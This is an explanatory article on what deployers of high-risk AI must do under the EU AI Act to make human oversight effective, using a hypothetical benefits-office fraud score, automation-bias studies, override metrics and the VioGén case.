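# Training, logging, registration and after-the-fact review: what organisations that use high-risk AI must do to make human oversight work

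## Who is a deployer, and why is a well-designed system not enough?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system's operation and outputs and have the power to disregard, correct or stop it. Lawmakers require it mainly where a wrong output can deprive someone of a job, a loan, a benefit or their liberty. In the European Union, the duty comes mostly from the AI Act, a June 2024 regulation that divides the work between the organisation that makes a system and the one that uses it.

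*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six main categories of actor in the Act's definitions, including importers and distributors. Providers and deployers matter most for oversight. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private non-professional use. Typical deployers are employers, banks, hospitals and public offices. One organisation can hold both roles, because "putting into service" includes supply for the organisation's own use in the consolidated text of July 2026, which is reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. A city that commissions a tool and runs it under its own name is therefore both provider and deployer. If it buys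 a finished product and uses it as sold, it is only a deployer.

A high-risk AI system is one that the law places under strict duties because of how it is used, for example in hiring, credit, welfare or policing. A model that predicts which customers will open a newsletter could share most of its code with one that predicts which claimants are committing fraud, but the law treats them differently because of what people do with the output.

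An organisational measure is something the deployer does with people, rules, time and records, rather than a feature of the system. For example, if the system has a button for rejecting a score, a rule that caseworkers may press it without a manager's signature is an organisational measure.

### A fraud score in a benefits office

A hypothetical municipal benefits office uses a system bought from a software company to check residents' applications for income support. The system compares each application with address, tax and employment records and produces a fraud-risk score between 0 and 100. The caseworker opens the file, sees the score at the top of the screen, reads the documents and decides whether to pay, ask for more evidence or pass the claim to investigators.

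The software company is the provider and the municipality is the deployer. The caseworker is the overseer, the person the deployer assigns to check the system's outputs. If she pays a claim with a score of 91 because the payslips and the lease are in order, her decision is an override, meaning that it departs from the system's output.

The caseworker formally makes every decision in this office, but the process may still be automated in effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that this is the case when an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. Whether the benefits office has human oversight therefore depends on what the caseworker does with the score, and there is a good deal of experimental evidence on what people in her position do.

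### Automation bias and its size

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. It produces errors of commission, where a person adopts a wrong output, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In the benefits office, a caseworker makes an error of commission when she stops an honest claimant's payment because of a high score, and an error of omission when she accepts a forged payslip because the score was only 6.

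Caseworkers need not be lazy to make either error. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that the bias is especially likely when a system works reliably, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, this habit can become what psychologists call learned carelessness. A provider that makes a score more accurate therefore leaves fewer errors to catch, but may also make caseworkers less inclined to look for those that remain.

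The best-known measurement comes from a radiology experiment that Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast-imaging findings that helps doctors decide the next step in a patient's care. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA.

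| Experience of the readers | Number of readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, more experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of the images right.

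These dramatic figures do not generalise well to clinical practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated, that an error rate of 12 in 40 far exceeds that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. He concludes that radiologists are susceptible to incorrect advice, but that the experiment gives no estimate of the effect in routine screening. It is also unclear whether the high error rate exaggerates or understates the effect, since readers who see a wrong suggestion in almost every third image have more reason for suspicion than readers who see one in a hundred. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so some of the wrong ratings may be mistakes they would have made unaided, and the drop may not be due to bias alone.

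A pathology experiment measured that last problem and found a much smaller number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first without AI and then, two weeks later, with a real AI model's predictions on screen. One kind of DNA test has a threshold of 25%, so an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. Of the 560 AI-aided estimates, 38 (about 7%) had gone from right to wrong in line with a wrong prediction. In another 29 cases, a correct prediction had turned a wrong estimate into a right one.

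Much of the gap between the 7% and the collapse in the mammography table comes from the studies' different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all AI-aided estimates, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Dratsch and colleagues looked only at images with a wrong suggestion, which were 12 of the 40. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of those images wrongly, which is about 24% of all their test readings. For the very experienced group, the equivalent figure is about 16%. The pathology result can also be converted to the narrower denominator. If the model had been on the wrong side of the threshold in a quarter of the 560 cases (a number chosen only for illustration), the same 38 reversals would be 27% of the cases in which it could do harm.

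The two figures also measure bias differently. The mammography figure covers every wrong rating, whereas the pathology figure covers only judgments that an expert had first got right alone. The pathology measure is stricter, though some of the 38 judgments may reflect ordinary variation between two readings of a borderline image. The participants' experience differed too. More than half of the pathology group had over 15 years of experience, while only 5 of the 27 radiologists were in the very experienced group.

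A threshold also hides smaller movements. When Rosbach and colleagues modelled the final estimates as a blend of the expert's earlier judgment and the AI's prediction, the weights were 0.55 and 0.44, so the experts relied on the AI nearly as much as on themselves. This is the anchoring effect, the pull of a number that someone has already seen. It need not be a mistake, since averaging two independent opinions is often sensible, but it persisted in weaker form when the AI's prediction was worse than the expert's own. Half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. Reversals were equally frequent with and without it (19 of 280 in each condition), but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth with the countdown, by 27.8 percentage points on average against 19.4. With so few reversals, this comparison is more a description than a test. These results suggest that a count of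 overturned decisions at the benefits office would miss part of the score's influence, such as a request for documents that the caseworker would not otherwise have sent.

There is also evidence of errors of omission. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately used a set of cases with many errors.

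Even so, the pathologists' estimates were more accurate overall with the AI than without it. In a randomised Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. So a system can improve decisions on average while the people around it become poor at catching its mistakes. A good average therefore does not show that human oversight, which is supposed to deal with those mistakes, is working.

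### What an overseer needs, and who can supply it

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk. In their account, a person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power), she knows about the risk and the action (epistemic access), she is able to carry the action through (self-control), and she wants to do so (fitting intentions). They count an overseer as effective if and only if all four conditions hold to a degree that suits the context. Plenty of one does not make up for the absence of another, so a caseworker who understands the score perfectly but has no way to depart from it is not an effective overseer.

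The provider can supply much of causal power by building in controls to reject the score, reverse its effects or stop the system. Only the deployer can make sure that using these controls changes anything. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases where a person seems able to influence the system but makes no real difference. By the EDPS's account, the Polish public employment service came close to this between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

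Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. A provider can help a lot with this, for example by displaying the records behind a score, indicating the system's confidence or documenting known weaknesses. But explanations have limits. The EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong treatment recommendations with simple, easily readable explanations made the clinicians' choices worse. The deployer's staff also hold some of the relevant knowledge. Suppose a claim scores 91 because seven unrelated adults share one address. A caseworker who knows that the address is a shelter can dismiss the score in seconds, but a newcomer, or a colleague with four minutes per file, may not be able to. It is up to the municipality to provide staffing, training and the time to open the rest of the file.

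Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean the overseer's ability to decide on a course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A provider can at least avoid adding to these problems, for instance by letting the caseworker slow the pace at which scores arrive. The employer is responsible for shifts, caseloads, breaks and the variety of the job.

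Fitting intentions are the hardest condition for a software company to influence. The overseer has to want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone whom the decision affects. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts when one person both uses the system to make decisions and checks its fairness, as the caseworker does. If her manager judges her by the number of frauds she finds, she has a reason to welcome high scores. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against welfare recipients' reported income from 2016 to 2019, many employees processed debt notices without proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to internal policies and performance targets that prioritised the volume of notices over their accuracy, and a clearer screen would not have changed those targets.

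Sterz and colleagues also list factors that usually help or hinder each condition. Their five technical design features, which include options to intervene and understandable outputs, support causal power and epistemic access, but none supports self-control or fitting intentions. Training supports all four conditions, and adequate job design supports all but causal power. This mapping is Sterz and colleagues' reasoned judgment, and they say parts of it need considerable empirical research, so it cannot be used to predict how many errors a given measure will prevent. Still, it explains fairly directly why two offices can buy the same well-designed product and end up with different oversight. The AI Act divides responsibilities in a similar way. It requires providers to build systems that people can oversee, and deployers to assign overseers with competence, training, authority and support.

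Human oversight also depends on a well-designed system. Extra staff cannot correct a score that is wrong in ways a caseworker cannot see from the file. The EDPS insists that oversight should complement a sound system and never be an excuse for deploying a defective one.

The deployer's measures apply at different stages in the benefits office. Before the launch, the municipality enters the system in a public register so that residents and journalists can find out that the office scores claims for fraud. The caseworker receives training before her first live file, which should prepare her to recognise a score that doesn't fit the documents. Authority and time matter when she must choose between the score and the file. Logs, the records made when the system runs or someone makes a decision, preserve the score she saw and what she did with it. Ex post review starts after the decision letter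 has gone out, when a colleague rechecks a sample of files, a claimant appeals, or an auditor examines a year of stopped payments.

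## How can an organisation tell whether human oversight works?

After a year with the fraud score, the benefits office might claim that every caseworker has a training certificate, that caseworkers now override 7% of scores, up from 3% before the course, and that the office makes fewer wrong decisions than it used to. Each claim needs its own evidence, because caseworkers can complete the training without changing how they work and override more scores without making better decisions.

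Only the claim about wrong decisions concerns the purpose of oversight. The EDPS calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to do that. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person notices inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person relies on good outputs and intervenes on bad ones well enough that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

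Training certificates and override counts are still worth collecting, although they are not evidence about outcomes. They are easy to collect, and if nobody has had any training or nobody has ever overridden a score, that is a reason to look closer.

### Counting overrides

Suppose the system gives a yes-or-no output on 1,000 claims and 100 of the outputs are wrong. If the office accepted every output, it would make 100 wrong decisions. Suppose also that two overseers each check all 1,000 claims and each override 70 outputs. Because there are only two possible answers, every override either corrects a wrong output or replaces a right one with a wrong decision.

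| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overrides | 40 | 10 |
| Mistaken overrides | 30 | 60 |
| Override rate | 70 of 1,000 = 7% | 70 of 1,000 = 7% |
| Catch rate | 40 of 100 = 40% | 10 of 100 = 10% |
| False override rate | 30 of 900 = 3.3% | 60 of 900 = 6.7% |
| Wrong decisions left | 100 − 40 + 30 = 90 | 100 − 10 + 60 = 150 |

The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and the false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that she overrides. A manager who tracked only the override rate would consider A and B equally good, even though A removes 10 errors and B adds 50.

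A low false override rate can do more harm than it seems to, because right outputs far outnumber wrong ones. Overseer A mistakenly overrides only one right output in 30, but the 30 errors this introduces offset most of the 40 she corrects. An overseer reduces errors only if the catch rate divided by the false override rate exceeds the number of right outputs per wrong output. Here that number is nine. The ratio is 12 for A and 1.5 for B, so A reduces errors and B does not.

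A's oversight can therefore do more harm than good after the system improves, even if she is no worse at her job. Suppose an update leaves only 10 wrong outputs in 1,000, and A keeps the same two rates. She now catches 4 errors and creates 33, so the office makes 39 wrong decisions where the system alone would have made 10. She might override less once she notices the improvement, but the office cannot assume so, and it can no longer use a measurement from before the update to judge whether her oversight helps.

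### Skill and readiness to override

An overseer may catch few errors because she cannot recognise them, or because she recognises many but is reluctant to act. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to separate these explanations. Psychologists use the theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise, and in oversight the signal is an error in the system's output. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is her general readiness to report an error at a given level of perceived evidence.

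In the simplest version of the model, the caseworker feels some degree of suspicion about every case and overrides the output whenever her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′, as the distance between the averages for signal and noise (here, wrong and correct outputs), measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, she cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

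The catch rate and the false override rate are enough to estimate d′, provided that suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for wrong and right outputs:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The result is about 1.6 for A and 0.2 for B. B is close to guessing, and no threshold would make her useful. The best she could do under this model is to accept almost everything, which leaves the system's 100 errors in place.

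A's threshold does matter. The table shows what the model predicts if her sensitivity stays at 1.6 and only her readiness to override changes.

| A's threshold | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| Lower (she overrides more readily) | 62 | 90 | 128 |
| Higher (she overrides less readily) | 27 | 13 | 86 |

Suppose a training course warns A about automation bias and she lowers her threshold for overriding. Her catch rate rises from 40% to 62%, which would look like a success in any evaluation that left out false overrides. But her wrong decisions rise from 90 to 128. She would do slightly better by overriding less than she did before the course.

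That holds only if all mistakes are equally bad. If each wrong output that A missed did five times as much harm as each mistaken override, the lower threshold would be the best of the three, with a weighted total of 280, compared with 330 for her observed behaviour and 378 for the higher threshold. So an organisation has to decide how harmful each kind of mistake is before it can sensibly tell its staff to override more or less often.

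Evaluations usually look at accuracy and at agreement with the AI, but neither reveals whether a system's design has changed people's threshold, which is how much evidence they demand before they decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this point about recommendation-driven systems, which propose an answer, and hypothesis-driven systems, which present evidence about possible answers. With hypothesis-driven systems, people kept thresholds similar to those they used without AI. Experts in the field were not immune to the shifts that a design could cause.

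### What 95% agreement means in Spain

People often cite high agreement with a system as evidence that its human overseers are rubber-stamping. One much-quoted figure concerns VioGén, a tool that Spanish police use to assess the risk of repeated domestic violence. When a woman reports her partner or former partner, an officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The tool weights the answers and combines them into one of five risk levels, which determines the police protection she receives. VioGén uses a fairly simple statistical formula rather than machine learning, but the officer has much the same choice as the caseworker with the fraud score.

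Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, had no access to the system's data and took the figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also traces it to a 2014 study. At one point the audit instead says 95% of officers, which is a different finding because a few officers could make most of the changes. Officials were still giving a figure of about 95% ten years later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The figure describes the system before the major overhaul that the government announced in January 2025, as reported in The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

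The 95% agreement rate limits what overrides can have achieved. Officers can raise a score but cannot lower it, so they could not correct overestimates of risk, and they could have corrected underestimates in at most 5% of cases. But without the tool's error rate, 95% agreement is compatible with both excellent oversight and none, because it does not show how many scores needed correcting. Suppose officers raised 50 scores in 1,000 assessments. If the tool had underestimated the danger in 50 cases, they may have caught every one. If it had underestimated 200, they caught a quarter at best. If it had underestimated only 10, at least 40 of their 50 changes were mistaken. In all three situations, they may also have caught none of the underestimates.

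The agreement rate also doesn't account for the officers' influence on the score. Officers fill in the questionnaire, and one who believes that a woman is in serious danger may mark more indicators as present, so some of the 95% may be officers agreeing with their own earlier judgment. Wrongly recorded answers are at least as worrying. Over 80% of the 31 women whom Eticas interviewed described problems with the questionnaire, including ambiguous questions and having to answer in a state of shock. If an officer records an answer wrongly and then accepts the resulting score, the agreement rate goes up.

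Interior Ministry figures in The Star show that about 8% of women with a negligible-risk score and 14% of those with a low-risk score reported further harm. These percentages do not supply the missing error rate, because some women whose risk was correctly assessed as low will still suffer violence. High scores are even harder to check. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), the ministry's own account of the tool, acknowledges that high scores trigger measures meant to prevent the predicted violence. If no attack follows, the score may have been too high or the protection may have worked.

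The killings of women whom VioGén had assessed are the most serious evidence against the tool. In a judicial review of 98 such cases, the tool had scored 55 of the victims (56%) as negligible or low risk. According to statistics reproduced by Eticas, 87% of all active cases in 2021 were at those two levels. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods, but it suggests that the scores carried some information about danger. The figures don't show in how many of the 55 cases the officer had grounds to raise the score, so they can't be used to estimate the catch rate.

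### Checklists and tests

An organisation can get better evidence by testing its overseers. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe options ranging from simple checklists to empirical tests. They derive sample checklist items from Article 14 of the AI Act, which sets out the human oversight that a high-risk system must allow. An auditor would check, for instance, that someone has told the overseer about automation bias, that she has received adequate training and that the system has a stop button. All these items concern whether a measure exists, and Overseer B could satisfy every one of them. Adding more items would not necessarily help, because the list of skills, working conditions and time limits that might matter has no natural end.

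In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set period while evaluators record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. The organisation can plant known errors among the cases. It can also compare two arrangements, such as different explanations of the score. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that participants in a 2025 research seminar discussed combining quantitative and qualitative methods as one option. This seems sensible, because a catch rate of 10% doesn't show whether overseers missed the other errors or noticed them but feared their manager's reaction.

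However, tests are expensive. They require people with experience in psychology or human-computer interaction, and one study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion. Results from one setting may not apply in another, and it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat a test after software updates or staff changes. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with the checklist and running an empirical test if the result is not clear enough. This would save money, but Overseer B's checklist result is clear, so it would not trigger the test that could expose her. It would be safer to choose where to test based on the harm that wrong decisions can cause.

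Their position paper does not test either method, so it does not estimate how often ineffective oversight would pass a checklist. They warn that without any concrete standard, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could defend in hindsight whatever it had done as the best possible option. Small businesses without a compliance department might also hesitate to use AI because they could not tell whether they were meeting the requirements.

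### Human alone, system alone, both together

To decide whether to use the system, the benefits office needs to know how many errors Overseer A would make without it, even if it already has an accurate catch rate. In the example, the system makes 100 errors alone and 90 with A, so her oversight reduces errors by 10. Whether the system is useful depends on how many errors A would make without any score on her screen. If she would make only 80, the office would do better to switch the system off. If she would make 120, the combination makes fewer errors than either A or the system alone, which is called synergy.

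An office can obtain all three results by recording the system's output on some cases without showing it to the caseworker. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) uses this arrangement in its account of randomised trials, where chance determines who receives the system's advice. The paper also describes how Ben-Michael and colleagues had earlier developed a method for the three-way comparison and applied it to a field experiment on a judge's pretrial release decisions.

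Wang and Baiocchi are mainly concerned that people change as they get used to a system. A caseworker may scrutinise every score in the first week and hardly look at the documents by the sixth month, or she may gradually learn which scores to distrust. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance, and only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose measuring four effects on people's outcomes at a given point in time.

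| Effect | Decision-makers who | Compared with those who |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | receive assistance for the first time now | have never had it |
| Habituation | have had assistance all along | receive it for the first time now |
| Global | have had assistance all along | have never had it |
| Skilling | had assistance until now and have just lost it | have never had it |

By these definitions, the global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Suppose the fraud score prevents 20 wrong decisions per 1,000 among caseworkers who are new to it, but habituation adds 30. The global effect is then 10 extra wrong decisions per 1,000, but a short pilot with new users would have shown an improvement. The skilling effect matters when the system fails. If caseworkers who lose access to the score do worse than colleagues who never had it, the office cannot count on them to take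 over.

In many trials, researchers randomly choose the cases in which a person sees the system's output, so the same person decides some cases with it and some without. Because the system has already influenced that person, even the decisions made without it are a poor measure of unaided human judgment. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased results if automation bias grows, if people tire of alerts or if they slowly learn when to trust the system. In their alternative, the stepped double wedge design, some people always have assistance, some never do, and the rest start or stop at staggered, randomly assigned dates.

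This design makes the estimates less precise, and a municipal office with a dozen caseworkers could hardly fill all these groups. A national agency could, as could several municipalities that use the same product. The method also assumes that the system stays unchanged during the trial and that caseworkers do not influence one another's decisions. The second assumption is unlikely to hold among people who share an office. The evidence for the design consists of mathematical derivations and simulations, which cannot show how large habituation would be in any particular workplace.

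### Cases with no clear right answer

All these calculations require someone to know which outputs were wrong. The office can often find out eventually that a payslip was forged, but an employer that rejects an applicant on a system's advice never learns how well she would have done the job. Requirements about the overseer's state of mind are similarly hard to check, because there is no agreed measure of whether someone understands a system's limitations well enough.

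Fairness is harder still, because it has several definitions that an organisation cannot satisfy all at once. Langer and colleagues argue that signal detection theory also applies to unfair outputs, but only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. Suppose a hiring system shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women. An overseer who adds women to the list is correcting errors if the standard is equal shortlisting rates, but some of the same overrides may be mistakes if the standard is equal chances for equally qualified applicants. Her catch rate therefore depends as much on the employer's choice of standard as on her skill. She may also be unable to notice the difference in shortlisting rates if she sees one application at a time. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat monitoring fairness between groups as a longer-term task that uses aggregate data.

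An organisation in this position can at least write down its standard before the test, so that it cannot pick a convenient one afterwards. It can also ask several experienced people to judge a sample of cases without seeing the system's output, and use their majority view as a provisional right answer. How often these people disagree also matters, because if they split on 15% of the cases, many of the overrides counted as mistaken may be decisions a competent colleague would have made too.

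## What does the law require of deployers?

Most of the AI Act's rules on human oversight are in two articles. Article 14 sets out how providers must design high-risk systems, and Article 26 lists what deployers must do. Neither article applies yet. A July 2026 amendment moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and access to essential services, so the benefits office is still preparing for these duties.

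The office cannot avoid these requirements by having a caseworker make the final decision. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), an article on a law firm's blog, the European Commission says in draft guidelines that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

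### How Article 14 divides the work

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and its context of use.

Article 14 describes two types of oversight measure, and a system can have one or both. The provider builds the first type into the system before selling it, where this is technically feasible. The deployer implements the second type, but the provider must still identify what those measures should be.

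Article 14 also lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table's left column follows the text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The right column gives examples of what the benefits office might have to add.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the office might have to add |
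|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation | Time to read the documentation, and someone to whom she can report odd scores |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Examples of wrong scores from the office's own files |
| Interpret the output correctly | Local knowledge, such as which addresses are shelters |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A rule that she may do so without a manager's signature |
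| Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | A way to process claims while the system is off |

Article 13 requires the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it follows those instructions. Instructions that set a maximum number of files per caseworker per day give the office a fairly concrete standard to meet, but if they only recommend that a trained person review each score, the office could comply and still allow four minutes per file.

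Providers have little commercial reason to write the stricter version, because a product that needs more staff is harder to sell. Article 9 gives them a limited legal reason to do so. When managing risks, a provider must consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and must offer training where appropriate. But the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. A caseload too high for careful checking is hard to fit into any of these categories.

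### Who must prevent automation bias?

One weakness of this division is how it treats automation bias. Article 14 names the bias but only requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of it, and Article 26 doesn't mention it.

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act leaves responsibility for preventing automation bias uneven and partly unsettled. Its explicit requirement falls on providers, but the bias also depends on the setting in which people use a system, which deployers control. An awareness requirement is also difficult to enforce, because an authority would have to establish what an overseer was thinking. They propose that both providers and deployers should be accountable, and that harmonised standards, the technical standards providers can follow to show compliance, should refer to current research on automation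 bias.

If a caseworker has read a warning about over-reliance and still accepts a wrong score, the provider can point to the warning, and the municipality, as deployer, can argue that no provision told it to reduce over-reliance. Article 26(2) weakens the municipality's argument, because it requires deployers to ensure that overseers have the necessary support, and someone who has no time to open the file arguably lacks it. This depends on a broad reading of "support", which the Act does not define.

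Article 26(3) helps the municipality a little, because it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities when implementing the provider's oversight measures. An authority that objected to the caseload would have to explain why this freedom does not cover caseloads. The stronger reading is probably that the office may choose how to staff its oversight, as long as the overseer can still do the job. No court has ruled on this, since the duty does not yet apply.

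Even if it were settled who is responsible, the law would still need to specify what they must do. A warning alone can even add errors, as in the example of Overseer A. A duty to reduce wrong decisions would fit the purpose of Article 14 better than a duty to create awareness, but someone would then have to measure how often decisions are wrong.

### The duties in Article 26

The 2026 amendment left Article 26 itself unchanged. The article's best-known requirement, in paragraph 2, is that deployers assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page shortens this to "competent human oversight", which leaves out authority and support. An office that relied on the summary might train its caseworkers without giving them the authority to depart from the system's score.

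The Act sets no minimum hours of training, no maximum caseload and no test that an overseer must pass, so what deployers must provide depends on how one reads "necessary". One could read the word modestly, so that a general course and a job description are enough. One could also argue that caseworkers who catch only 10% of wrong scores, as Overseer B did, evidently lack something necessary. The second reading would make a measured catch rate relevant evidence, although Article 26 doesn't require anyone to measure it.

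Paragraph 4 requires the deployer to ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The benefits office controls what its clerks type into an application form but may have no control over the national tax register. The paragraph does not mention accuracy, which is surprising because an officer can easily record an answer wrongly in a questionnaire such as VioGén's. Data protection law has its own accuracy principle, however, so deployers are still not free to enter wrong data.

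#### Monitoring, suspension and incidents

Paragraph 5 requires the deployer to monitor the system based on the instructions for use. The deployer's further duties depend on what it finds.

- Where relevant, it passes information to the provider, which must keep monitoring its product after sale.
- If it has reason to consider that using the system according to the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must also suspend use of the system. (Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that enforce the Act.)
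- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Suppose the benefits office discovers that the fraud score rises sharply when someone has moved house twice in a year, and that many of these people fled domestic violence. Under the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, taken from the consolidated version of 27 July 2026, the office must act if it has "reason to consider" that the use "may" result in a risk, even without proof that the system discriminates. Caseworkers would then have to process applications without the score, even if they have come to depend on it.

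The duty to suspend is demanding, but it begins only when the deployer has reason to suspect a risk. A deployer that never compares its decisions with later outcomes will find fewer such reasons than one that checks carefully. The instructions for use can reduce this problem by specifying what to monitor. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU internal governance rules fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with those rules, and police forces need not share sensitive operational data.

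#### Telling workers and affected people

Paragraph 7 requires an employer to inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to a high-risk system before using it at the workplace. This clearly covers a warehouse that uses software to evaluate its pickers. It is less clear whether it covers the caseworkers in the benefits office, because they use the system to score claimants. If the municipality also used the system to rank caseworkers by their speed, they would be subject to it too. The paragraph itself only requires employers to inform workers and does not give workers a veto, although national labour law may give them more rights.

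For uses listed in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive areas, paragraph 11 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes decisions about them or assists in making them. Assisting includes giving a score to a caseworker who then makes up her own mind. A claimant who knows about the score can ask whether it influenced the decision, but paragraph 11 doesn't entitle her to see it. Article 86 contains a separate right to an explanation.

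Deployers must also keep the automatically generated logs that they control, in most cases for at least six months. Those that are public authorities must comply with registration duties, and all deployers must cooperate with the authorities. Where data protection law requires deployers to assess risks to personal data, they must use the information supplied by the provider to do so.

#### When the deployer becomes a provider

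All this assumes that the municipality remains a deployer. Under Article 25, it takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk afterwards, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. The last case is easy to overlook. An office might buy a general-purpose chatbot for drafting letters and later configure it to sort benefit applications by suspicion of fraud. It would then have to meet the design requirements as well, including those in Article 14.

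The amendment made the original supplier's duties more specific. The supplier must tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes and give it targeted technical access, including for testing. These duties don't apply if the supplier clearly specified beforehand that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. In that case, the municipality could have to meet all the obligations of a provider with little of the information it needs to do so.

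### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, when they use any Annex III system other than those for critical infrastructure. It also covers deployers that use AI to evaluate creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A private company that uses AI to reject job applicants generally falls outside the article, even though its system is high-risk and the company must comply with Article 26 in full.

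The assessment has six parts. For the fraud score, the municipality would have to describe:

1. the process in which caseworkers use the score;
2. how long and how often the office intends to use the system;
3. which groups of people it is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to those groups;
5. how the office implements human oversight, according to the instructions for use;
6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements.

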